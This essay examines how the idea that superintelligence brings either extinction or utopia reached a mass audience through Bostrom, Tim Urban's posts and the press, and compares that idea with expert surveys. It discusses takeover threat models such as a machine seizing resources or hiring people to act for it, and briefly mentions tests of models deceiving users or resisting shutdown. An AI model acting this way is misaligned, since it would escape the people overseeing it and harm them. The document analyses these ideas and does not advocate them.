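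If this was Urban's source, he changed it substantially. The diagram describes a singleton, a single power with no opponents, that already takes care of its long-term future. Humanity in 2015, by contrast, was divided into about two hundred states, several of which had nuclear weapons aimed at each other. The upper attractor is power, which the singleton could use for anything. A patient machine whose goal was to make paperclips could reach it and fill the universe with paperclips.

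The two accounts also disagree about what humanity lacks. Urban reports Bostrom as believing that nothing on Earth has yet been intelligent enough to fall off the good side of the beam. But in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a wise singleton could reach the upper attractor with no more intelligence or technology than people already have, which implies that humanity lacks unity and patience.

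### Doom as a question

Bostrom titled the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence* "Is the default outcome doom?" He built the case for yes from three premises: the possibility that the first superintelligence would gain a decisive lead over every rival, the orthogonality thesis, and instrumental convergence. Together they suggest that the machine could have inhuman goals, take the resources people need to survive, and quickly drive humanity extinct.

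"Default" here means what happens if nobody finds a way to control the machine or give it suitable goals. Bostrom said the reasoning had loose ends and devoted the next several chapters to possible ways to avoid the default outcome. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, an admiring journal review, Brundage (2015) took the book's lesson to be that designers need to choose a superintelligent agent's goals with great care. Brundage also thought the book "hardly settles the issue" of whether one project could race ahead of the rest of the world.

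Without that lead the case for doom is much weaker, and Bostrom gave a chapter to worlds in which many powers share the technology. He compared human workers to the horses that engines replaced. Wages might fall below what a person needs to live on, while owners of capital grew rich. Digital minds might multiply until most of them earned only their upkeep. One of his section titles is "Voluntary slavery, casual death", and he even considered an economy that kept growing with nobody conscious left to enjoy it. He didn't assume these worlds would last, and the chapter ends with ways a singleton might form later. Still, most of the worlds he described after superintelligence are neither extinction nor utopia.

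The book also has far more hedging than its reputation suggests. "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong," Bostrom wrote in the preface, with an endnote that reads "I don't know which ones." He apologised for the "unsightly smudge" that words like "possibly" and "might" had left on the text. In a passage that Brundage quotes, he summed up expert opinion by writing that "a wide range of outcomes may have a significant chance of occurring", including extinction and extremely good results. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl. Two or three birds stay behind to work on taming owls, and nobody knows if they succeed. Urban's retelling includes the ignored warnings but leaves out the birds who work on taming.

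Careful wording can also hide a strong opinion. Khatchadourian sensed "an argument being built" beneath Bostrom's mapping of scenarios, and perhaps a fear of being open about it. Bostrom admits to probable mistakes in his preface, but he also writes there, "Our fate would be sealed," and describes superintelligence as "probably the last challenge we will ever face", whether humanity succeeds or fails. Urban ends his post with almost the same phrase but drops the "probably".

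### What Urban kept and what he changed

Urban's largest merger of sources combines Kurzweil with Bostrom. Part 1 of his posts presents Kurzweil's accelerating history and Part 2 presents Bostrom's dangerous superintelligence, so readers will naturally take the first as support for the second. Bostrom had already rejected that support. On the first page of his opening chapter, he wrote that his was "not a book about 'technological acceleration'", and on the next he complained that the word "singularity" had acquired an "aura of techno-utopian connotations". In 2009 he had also criticised Kurzweil for charting fast-moving fields such as computing. Economic growth, he argued, reflects useful technology of every kind, and the world economy was doubling only about every twenty years.

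| Subject | In the sources | In the Wait But Why posts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Bostrom: probably only one chance | One and only one shot | Kept |
| Control | Good: the machine must be docile | "Will it be a nice god?" | Kept, in new words |
| Grounds for expecting superintelligence | Kurzweil relies on growth curves; Bostrom doesn't | Growth curves lead into Bostrom's case | Merged |
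| The upper end | Great capability, for good or ill | Immortality for the species and for each person | Merged |
| Survival in a failed or poor future | Stagnation, false utopia, a crowded digital economy | A few examples with no place on the beam | Mostly dropped |
| Takeoff | Brundage quotes Bostrom: a slow one "cannot be excluded" | Bostrom thinks a fast one most likely | More certain |
| When the middle disappears | Over centuries or longer | When superintelligence arrives, perhaps in 2060 | More certain |

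Urban didn't invent the two-way split, and Bostrom was using it in public at the time. In *A Difficult Topic*, a short piece for the website Edge, Bostrom (2015) wrote that superintelligence "could well be the best thing or the worst thing" in human history. Further down, he softened this by allowing that an easy solution might turn up or that things might work out with no special effort. Later that year, Khatchadourian described three "panoramas" in Bostrom's view of the future, one of them a world much like the present, and reported that Bostrom favoured "the far ends of possibility".

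Some critics blamed Bostrom for that reason. The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for the technology think tank IEET, objected to starting from total annihilation because he thought a disaster that killed a large part of humanity was much more likely. Bostrom had considered such disasters but decided that they mattered less over the very long run. In 2009 he discussed a pandemic that killed 95% of the world's people, and he described the collapse of global civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind" if people could recover from it.

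Urban's own contribution was to combine two of Bostrom's scales. One measures how capable a civilisation might become, from extinct to astronomically powerful. The other measures how much of humanity's potential it would realise, and puts extinction at the bottom with every other existential catastrophe. A tyranny that ruled the galaxy for a billion years would be near the top of the first scale and near the bottom of the second. Urban's balance beam has no place for such a tyranny, because it treats any species that can no longer die out as having reached the good outcome.

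## How did the view reach a mass audience, and why did it appeal?

In the autumn of 2013, superintelligence was a subject for science fiction and a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts. Two years later it had a best-selling book, several famous endorsers and a long profile in *The New Yorker*. The works that brought it to a wider public didn't all describe the same two outcomes, and some described only one.

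### From *Our Final Invention* to the demon

James Barrat, a television documentary maker, published *Our Final Invention* in October 2013. He had interviewed many of the leading people in AI and was convinced that humanity was heading for trouble. A review on Scientific American's blog network, also titled *Our Final Invention*, summarized the central idea that a superintelligent AI might gain enough power to "either solve all our problems or kill us all". The reviewer, who knew Barrat and was an unpaid adviser to MIRI, thought the second outcome more likely.

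Further down, the reviewer was much less certain. AI might turn out less transformative than Barrat expected, and most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover. A cautious reader could also object that AGI was "essentially never in the news". The reviewer answered that climate change had been just as obscure in the 1970s.

The film *Transcendence*, starring Johnny Depp, opened in April 2014. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, together with Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, used it as an occasion to write an article about AI. They called AI "potentially the best or worst thing to happen to humanity in history" and complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the risks. Eugene Wei quoted the article on 22 April in a blog post, *We should take Skynet seriously*, and The Independent published the article on 1 May under a headline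 that began with Hawking's name.

In that sentence, the four scientists said that both extremes were possible, but they didn't say how likely anything in between was. The same article discussed autonomous weapons and an economy of "great wealth and great dislocation", both of which could leave people alive in a worse world. A reader who remembered only "best or worst" would have a more extreme view than the scientists had stated.

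The article also compared AI to a superior alien civilisation that tells humanity it will arrive in a few decades, and humanity replies that it will leave the lights on. Muehlhauser knew the comparison was Russell's but predicted that people would credit it to Hawking because Hawking was more famous.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer and became a *New York Times* best-seller, although Khatchadourian calls it "a dense meditation". In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom told an interviewer that one of his aims was to draw more attention to what would happen if AI research succeeded. On 2 August Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended it, and asked during a talk in China how people could fail to see "what a huge challenge this is".

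Musk made his best-known remark about AI on 24 October 2014, in reply to an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports him saying that, if he had to guess, the biggest existential threat was probably AI. He compared AI developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon, and said that "it doesn't work out".

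Reporters repeated the demon comparison from Musk's talk but left out that he was guessing about the的 threat. Live Science ran a headline presenting it as fact that AI is humanity's biggest existential threat, and Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms". According to an article quoted in ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried*, his views on AI "first went viral" after the talk. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI could "spell the end of the human race". By the end of 2014, the most quotable statements from famous people were about extinction, while the utopian predictions still came mostly from Kurzweil.

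### How many people read Urban?

Urban published Part 1 on 22 January 2015 and Part 2, which combined the extinction and utopia halves of the view, before the end of the month. By the time Part 2 appeared, people had shared Part 1 about 22,000 times on social media. On 4 February, Kottke (2015) linked to both posts on his long-running blog, in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. He quoted the passage about a machine 170,000 times more intelligent than a human and didn't question the number. In March, Futurist Gerd's *Must-read piece by Tim Urban (WaitButWhy)* (2015) repeated Urban's claim that no topic mattered more for the future.

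People who worked on AI risk welcomed the posts. In May 2015 Muehlhauser judged that they were "probably now among the most-read introductions to the topic" since Kurzweil's book. In June Guan called them "a perfect primer for the layperson" in the Future of Life Institute's notice. Muehlhauser gave no figures, and the institute's recommendation shows that it approved of the posts but not how many people read them.

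Most of the published readership figures are for the whole blog. The Missing Slate, a magazine, reported that Wait But Why had 2 million unique visitors a month and more than 100,000 newsletter subscribers. Next Big Idea Club reported an average of over 1.5 million monthly visitors, with some months above 10 million, and more than 300,000 subscribers. In 2018, Y Combinator introduced Urban as someone whose posts people had read "millions of times", a figure that included his writing on AI, Musk and the search for aliens.

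None of these sources gives a count for the two AI posts alone. There is also no figure for how many people read Gizmodo's copy, how many of those who opened Part 2 finished it, or how many had already encountered the idea. The 22,000 shares can't be used to estimate readership, because some people share articles they haven't finished and far more read without sharing. "Among the most-read introductions" is therefore a reasonable guess by a well-placed observer, and nobody has published anything firmer.

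Individual readers' responses to the posts are easier to see. Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), a note on a personal blog, called the likeliest outcomes "startlingly binary: extinction or immortality". The same year, Keefner (2016), in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, shared Part 2 with people who follow the self-service kiosk business, under a line that included the words "either going to be a dream or a nightmare". His own comment was "long read but good". Neither mentioned Urban's neutral camp or the villain who keeps control of the machine. Two bloggers can't represent millions of readers, but their posts show how easily a one-line summary could leave out Urban's qualifications.

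### On stage and in *The New Yorker*

Bostrom gave a TED talk in March 2015. He repeated Good's line about the last invention humanity would need to make, and imagined people a million years from now deciding that getting AI right was the one thing humanity did this century that mattered. Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster, spoke at a TED event in June 2016. He said that humanity was building "some sort of god" and should make sure it was one "we can live with".

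Harris also asked his audience to picture two doors. Behind the first, AI stops improving, which he thought would take something like a nuclear war. Behind the second, it keeps improving until it surpasses people, which could mean something other than extinction or utopia. He asked what would happen if the machine did exactly what its makers wanted, a question Urban mostly avoided. Under current politics, he thought, a few people might become enormously rich while unemployment reached unprecedented levels, and rival powers might go to war to stop the first country to reach superintelligence. This famous talk therefore spent several minutes on bad futures in which humanity survives.

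Khatchadourian's profile appeared on 23 November 2015 with the subtitle "Will artificial intelligence bring us utopia or destruction?" His text was subtler than the subtitle. He complained that the debate had played out on blogs and in the popular press, where headlines promised either doom or a reprieve from it. He also reported that it had become hard to take a middle position in public, partly because Bostrom's book had helped to polarise the debate.

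In a 2017 paper, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of *New York Times* articles that mentioned AI. They found that discussion of AI had grown sharply since 2009 and had stayed more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, although worry about losing control of AI had increased in recent years. They studied only one newspaper and measured hopes and fears separately, so their results don't show how often an article presented utopia and extinction as the only choices. The results do suggest that Musk's remark about a demon was an exception in fairly optimistic coverage.

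### The view as a religion

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued that popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec share the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, the present world is unsatisfying, a radical change is near, and afterwards the saved will live in a new world with perfected bodies. In the AI books, the equivalent of a perfected body is a mind running on a computer. Geraci was describing hopeful writers. Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion and AI, has also studied fearful ones, and treats hope and despair about AI as parts of one apocalyptic tradition. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker argued that technology billionaires find a kind of salvation in such futures, including an escape from death.

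Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, told Khatchadourian more bluntly that people thought the argument was about technology when "it is really about religion". He said this made the argument hard to have honestly, since nobody likes to criticise other people's religions.

The version that programmers passed around came from one of their own. Maciej Cegłowski (2016), in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk to web developers in Zagreb, called the belief "Religion 2.0" and described it as "a clever hack". Committed atheists can't start by believing in God, but they can imagine building something with all of God's powers. It will be benevolent if they program it properly, and the Devil if they don't. The believers feel that they must act at once, a few heroes have to save the world, "and of course, they need money!" Cegłowski counted four separate routes to immortality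 in the literature:

1. Medical nanotechnology keeps the body young.
2. A scan of the brain lets a person live on in a computer.
3. A superintelligence rebuilds the dead from records and other people's memories of them.
4. If the world is already a simulation, whoever runs it may have kept backups.

Urban's posts fit much of this description. They put the end within readers' lifetimes, give humanity two final destinations, and present a handful of experts as seeing what everyone else is missing. Urban had already called the machine a god in Part 1. In his interview with Y Combinator, he said that a "monster god" was running towards humanity and would turn out either benevolent or very bad. He also said that whoever solved AI safety would be "basically a god in the future world", with everything named after them. His interviewer, Craig Cannon, said that "you could think about it as a religion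 basically."

But Jewish and Christian apocalypses promise that the right side will win, and they judge people, sending the faithful and the wicked to different places. In the Wait But Why posts, nobody knows which outcome is coming, and everyone shares it, so believers die along with sceptics if the engineers get it wrong. Kurzweil's version is much closer to the religious pattern than Bostrom's, because he confidently gives a date for the merger with machines and a plan for living to see it.

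### Does the resemblance count against it?

Cegłowski knew that calling something a religion doesn't refute it, and he distinguished two ways of judging a strange claim. In his example, people in funny robes come to the door and say that a UFO will land in two years. A householder who takes what he calls the inside view listens to their arguments and may find no flaw in them, while one who takes the outside view notices the robes, the remote compound and the way they all speak in unison, and concludes that this is a cult. Cegłowski distrusted his own reaction to clever arguments. In his twenties he used to listen to a late-night radio show about conspiracies while driving through the Vermont woods, and would pull over under a streetlight, convinced that aliens were about to take him.

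In MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (January 2017), Matthew Gray accepted part of this. He agreed that most people who expected the world to transform soon had been wrong, and that it is reasonable to hold an idea's weirdness against it at first. But once someone has heard the arguments, he thought, how odd the believers look should count for little. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and the only way to tell which one can do it is to look at "the arguments and the results". Similarly, many people had wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason was wrong.

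Gray was right that the resemblance can't show that the claim is false, and Cegłowski's own opening example supports him. In the 1940s, physicists asked whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. The end of the world they considered was near and total, and only a small group could see it coming, but pointing out how biblical it sounded would have taught nobody anything. The physicists did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety.

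But the example also supports Cegłowski. The physicists could settle the matter because, as he said, they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody knows laws of intelligence that could be used to calculate what a superintelligence would do. When an argument is hard to check, the record of similar arguments deserves more weight than Gray gave it, and so does the fact that people badly want half of the conclusion to be true. Gray conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions was "a huge problem". Unlike most prophets, he also named five beliefs and said that losing any of them would bring him closer to Cegłowski's side, including the belief that a machine can grow in power without growing in benevolence.

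Half of Cegłowski's talk addressed the merits of the arguments for superintelligence rather than religion. He thought the arguments were "somewhat silly," and Gray answered him point by point.

| Subject | Cegłowski | Gray |
|---|---|---|
| Power over others | For all his brilliance, Stephen Hawking couldn't talk a cat into its carrier | A machine with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the cat, and people are easier to persuade than cats |
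| Goals | Complex minds probably have complex motives, so a paperclip machine might write poems about paperclips | A corporation plans in complicated ways for the simple goal of profit |
| Ambition | His cleverest friend lay around playing *World of Warcraft* | Modest machines would be safer, but companies have reasons to build ambitious ones |
| Learning | Children need years among other people before they are intelligent | AlphaGo was about two years old when it had played roughly as many games as Lee Sedol, who was 33 |
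| Safety | Nobody can build even a secure webcam | That is a reason to start with machines that have small, limited tasks |

Gray has the stronger argument about the cat, since so much of the world's business already runs through email and online payments. Neither man had evidence about what goals a superintelligence would have. Gray's answer on safety is the most interesting for the extinction-or-utopia view. If engineers can get useful work out of capable machines by keeping their tasks small, powerful AI could exist for a long time without leading to either extinction or utopia.

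Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended Cegłowski's talk ten years after he gave it, and repeated his line that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but inaccessible to experiment. Cegłowski had qualified this with "given our current technology". Researchers can now test part of the subject by giving existing AI models the chance to deceive their users or resist being switched off, though they still can't test what a superintelligence would do.

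### Plainer reasons

Even if the religious comparison is accurate, it can't explain the timing. Joy and Yudkowsky had given their warnings years earlier, and Barrat's book already described an end that was near, two possible fates and a small group of people who understood. Yet the *Scientific American* reviewer still said in 2013 that AGI was hardly ever in the news, so something else must have changed between then and 2015.

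The view reached a mass audience partly because AI itself had improved. Neural networks had begun to beat old records in recognising speech and images, and Khatchadourian suggested that Bostrom's book resonated because everyday technology seemed increasingly able to reason. Famous people had also begun to talk about the danger. A journalist who would never have written about orthogonality, the idea that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, could write about Elon Musk comparing AI to summoning a demon.

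Popular coverage also blurred the differences between famous people's views on AI. In January 2017 the notes for Success Podcast's *Artificial Intelligence, Cryogenics, & Procrastination with Wait But Why's Tim Urban* described AI as what Musk, Gates and Hawking "all consider the single greatest threat to humanity". Musk had said something close to that, but with a "probably". Gates had called AI a huge challenge, and Hawking's 2014 article had called it potentially both the best and the worst thing in history. The notes attributed the most alarming of these opinions to all three men.

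According to the same notes, poverty, climate change and war "melt away in the face of one massively important issue". This is a large part of the view's appeal, because a person who accepts it no longer has to choose among many worthy causes, and any effort on the one that remains seems to matter enormously. Urban made a similar claim in Part 2, where he wrote that when superintelligence will come and which side of the beam humanity will land on is "the only question any human should currently be asking". A future with several possible outcomes, most of them partly good, would be harder to get excited about.

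Urban's writing style was also part of the appeal. He told Y Combinator that he tries to raise his own knowledge of a subject from a layman's two or three out of ten to about a six, then takes the reader through the same process with "a lot more pictures, more storytelling", so that they have more fun than he did. Part 2 opens with a mock series title in which Urban can't believe what he is reading or see why "everyone isn't talking about this", so nervous readers learn at once that he is as startled as they are. *The Missing Slate* credited the blog's appeal mainly to its optimism and described its style as "self-help meets science fiction".

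Urban could evidently draw a crowd without writing about immortality or the end of the world, which suggests that his style mattered. *Next Big Idea Club* lists viral posts by him on procrastination and on why he finds it hard to urinate next to another man. Bostrom's book has many endnotes and none of Urban's stick figures, but it also sold well, so the stakes and the endorsements must have mattered more there.

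Nobody has tested whether readers respond differently to Urban's posts and to an equally funny version that includes many outcomes between extinction and utopia. How much the jokes, the billionaires and the promise of eternal life each contributed to the view's success is therefore a matter of judgement. The evidence is stronger for the jokes and the billionaires, but the religious pattern may still explain why people remembered the two endings out of everything Urban wrote on the subject.

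## Did AI researchers expect only extreme outcomes?

Urban's main evidence about expert opinion was a single survey, in which experts assigned more than half of the probability to outcomes between the extremes. The questionnaire offered five answers about the outcome of human-level AI, but Urban merged them into three by combining "on balance good" with "extremely good" and "on balance bad" with "extremely bad". He reported a 52% chance of a good or extremely good outcome, 31% of a bad or extremely bad one and 17% of a roughly neutral one, and concluded that the experts were "pretty sure this will be a huge deal".

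### The survey Urban used

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short online questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. The first had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI) in Thessaloniki, and many of its members distrusted claims of easy progress. The second had attended two Oxford conferences on AGI and its risks. The third was EETN, the Greek association of AI researchers, and the fourth, TOP100, was the hundred most-cited living authors in the field. The survey received only 170 responses, about a third of them from EETN and TOP100, which had no connection with a conference, although Urban described "hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences".

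Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents first picked the research approaches they thought most likely to lead to HLMI. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. They also estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty years.

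| Group | Responses | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

In the last question, respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity "in the long run". The table shows the average answers, with totals for the extreme and middle outcomes in the last two columns. Because of rounding, some groups' answers add up to one percentage point more or less than 100%.

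| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) | **Two extremes** | **Three middle answers** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% | 35% | 64% |
| AGI | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% | 52% | 49% |
| EETN | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% | 37% | 63% |
| TOP100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 28% | 72% |
| All | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% | 42% | 58% |

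Only the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 responses, put more than half of its probability on the extreme outcomes. The most-cited researchers put 72% of theirs on the outcomes in between, and "on balance good" received by far the largest share.

Even the 42% overstates support for the extinction-or-utopia view, because an existential catastrophe can leave people alive and a future can be extremely good without being a utopia. Urban guessed that the neutral share would have been lower if the question had been about superintelligence, and he may be right. But the question asked about the long run, and the median respondent gave superintelligence a 75% chance of arriving within thirty years of HLMI.

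Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought the whole subject confused would refuse to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did refuse, writing "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They followed up with 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more responses, too few to settle the matter. They also stressed that they aimed to gauge expert opinion, not to offer well-founded predictions.

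### What an average can't show

An average forecast of 52% for good outcomes, 17% for neutral and 31% for bad could come from 170 respondents who all gave exactly those probabilities. It could also come from 88 people who were certain of a good outcome, 29 who were certain of a neutral one and 53 who were certain of a bad one.

If half of a group were sure of utopia and the other half sure of extinction, the group's average forecast would have a peak at each end, even though no member thought both were possible. Conversely, an average that is highest in the middle can include people whose own forecasts have two peaks.

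An average limits how many respondents could have answered like Ann, the invented forecaster who gave extinction and utopia 40% each, or 80% in total. If the average for the extremes is 42%, at most 52% of respondents can have put 80% or more there, because 0.52 × 80% is about 42%. Reaching that limit would require everyone else to have put 0% on the extremes. For the TOP100 group, the limit is 35%, or ten of 29 people. The true numbers are probably well below these limits.

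### How Urban reached 2060

Urban calculated the 2060 date for superintelligence from the survey's answers, but no respondent gave that date. He started from the median year for HLMI, 2040. The median estimates of the chance that superintelligence would follow were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. He guessed that the chance would reach 50% after about twenty years, which is reasonable because a straight line between the two estimates crosses 50% at about nineteen years. He added 20 to 2040 and called the result the "median opinion".

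Medians don't add up in this way. Suppose a builder has two jobs to do one after the other, and each has a 60% chance of taking ten days and a 40% chance of taking a hundred. Each job's median is ten days, so the sum of the medians is twenty. But there is only a 36% chance that both jobs take ten days, so the total will probably be at least 110. The forecasts for HLMI were similarly lopsided, with medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates. When forecasts have long tails like this, adding medians tends to give a date that is too early.

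The choice of respondents also matters. The TOP100 researchers gave 2050 for HLMI and a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of that, so Urban's method would put superintelligence in 2080 for this group. All the dates assumed that science would continue without major disruption, and the averages left out the seven people who answered "never" to the 50% question.

Urban backed up the survey with a poll that James Barrat took at the annual AGI conference, in which 42% expected AGI by 2030, another 25% expected it by 2050, and only 2% said never. Urban called these results "pretty similar" to Müller and Bostrom's, but people from an AGI conference were also the largest group in their survey. By contrast, at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of the 123 respondents said that machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

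Urban told his readers in 2015 that the median expert expected AGI in 25 years. Müller and Bostrom had already warned that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when they are made.

### Muehlhauser's corrections

In his reply of May 2015, Muehlhauser advised readers to use the TOP100 figures, because the combined figures included many people who weren't AI scientists. He admitted that moving the date from 2040 to 2050 made little difference. He also pointed out that only a minority expected a very quick move from AGI to superintelligence, as Urban's second post showed.

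Muehlhauser's more important correction was to Urban's chart of expert camps, which placed the worried experts near the middle. Muehlhauser wrote that many of them were roughly 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would cause human extinction. They thought humanity had only a small chance of getting a well-aligned machine. He also knew a more hopeful researcher who put the chance of a really good outcome at about 65% and the chance of extinction at about 35%.

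In these forecasts, almost all the probability goes to the two extremes. Muehlhauser gave no names or numbers, but he ran one of the main institutes in the field and knew these people. His account suggests that many people who worked on AI risk expected either extinction or utopia, while the most-cited AI researchers mostly expected an outcome between the two. Urban's phrase "the people who know the most about this" could describe either group.

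Muehlhauser also found technical errors. Some were trivial, such as Urban's figure of 100 billion neurons in the human brain, when a better estimate was 86 billion. Others supported Urban's argument. Urban had written that scientists had recently emulated a flatworm's brain, suggesting that an ant, a mouse and eventually a person might follow. "No we haven't," Muehlhauser replied. Urban had also given 2030 as an optimistic estimate for reverse-engineering the human brain, but Muehlhauser doubted that any neuroscientist expected it by then. As evidence of Kurzweil's good record, Urban linked to a claim that 86% of his predictions had come true. Kurzweil had graded those predictions himself, and independent graders scored him much lower.

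Urban had also written that most plans for reaching AGI relied on AI improving itself. Muehlhauser questioned this. He expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before AGI, and said that almost nobody in 2015 was working directly on the kind of self-improvement that an intelligence explosion would need. More people now work on it directly, and *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on researchers' unease about it.

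Urban feared that developers would give early systems a crude goal and plan to fix it later. Muehlhauser suspected that most such systems couldn't be made safe with any goal, and he thought this last point might be his most important. He compared the task to that of a security expert given three years to make Microsoft Windows unhackable, though it was never designed to be. In 2017 he added a note that experts disagreed widely about this.

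### The same question, asked again

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked the outcome question again in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues, rather than relying on people who had chosen to attend a conference about AGI. It also defined HLMI more strictly, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)* reports the 2016 results. The median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one. *Forecasting AI Progress (2022)* covers a separate 2019 survey in which 524 researchers answered the same question. Their medians, from best outcome to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%. These add up to only 75% because each is the median for a separate item, not part of one person's forecast.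 The questionnaire's example of an extremely good outcome, "rapid growth in human flourishing", is much more modest than immortality.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of the series, which had 2,778 respondents in October 2023. Of these, 2,704 answered the outcome question, compared with 559 people in 2022. Between the two surveys, the average probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the average for both extremes together fell slightly. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that the median for extremely good outcomes was 10% in both years, half the 2016 figure, while the median for extremely bad ones stayed at 5%.

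In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes, which is good evidence for the claim that outcomes *could* be extreme. Even among those who thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones, nearly half gave at least 5% to something like extinction. But only one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes 25% or more, so at most one in ten could have shared Ann's forecast of 40% at each end. The summary figures don't rule out that others put nearly all their probability on extremely good outcomes. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* links to the anonymised responses, so anyone can make an exact count.

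AI researchers also worried about harms short of extinction. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them about eleven dangers over the next thirty years, 86% felt substantial or extreme concern about false information, 73% about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% about worsening inequality.

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the results weren't caused by worried people being more likely to respond. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median probability, 5%, of extinction or something comparable. Women were less likely than men to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the population surveyed, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much.

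The wording of the questions mattered more, especially for dates. The 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast. It gave the same chance for every *occupation* by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, but the dates are 69 years apart, so any single expert date for human-level AI depends on which question was asked.

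Newer surveys mostly use different questions. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* reports that the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would be a very large effect, but ordinary human history could continue.

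Survey figures are easy to misstate, as the same panel's organisers did when they first published a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panellists had instead predicted what share of the panel would later say that rapid progress best described the world, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The institute corrected its report after readers complained.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected answers from 421 people around the end of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of the respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, twice the share of researchers who did so in 2023. Epoch AI considered such views fairly common in the AI safety community, so the difference probably reflects who took part.

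More than half of the AI researchers surveyed in a study that Sandle reported in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, about 35% had wanted slower progress, though that question was worded differently. A person can want a slowdown without thinking that extinction and utopia are the only possibilities.

### One number for doom

People who discuss AI risk often ask each other for a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability of disaster. Estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* points out that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. The superforecasters in the table are people with strong records of predicting world events.

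| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, with no time limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
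| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, caused by human inability to control AI | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Existential catastrophe | Effectively zero |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Existential catastrophe | 99% |

The last two groups of researchers gave inconsistent estimates. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall, yet it got the higher estimate. The groups were random samples of the same population, so the difference most likely came from the wording of the questions.

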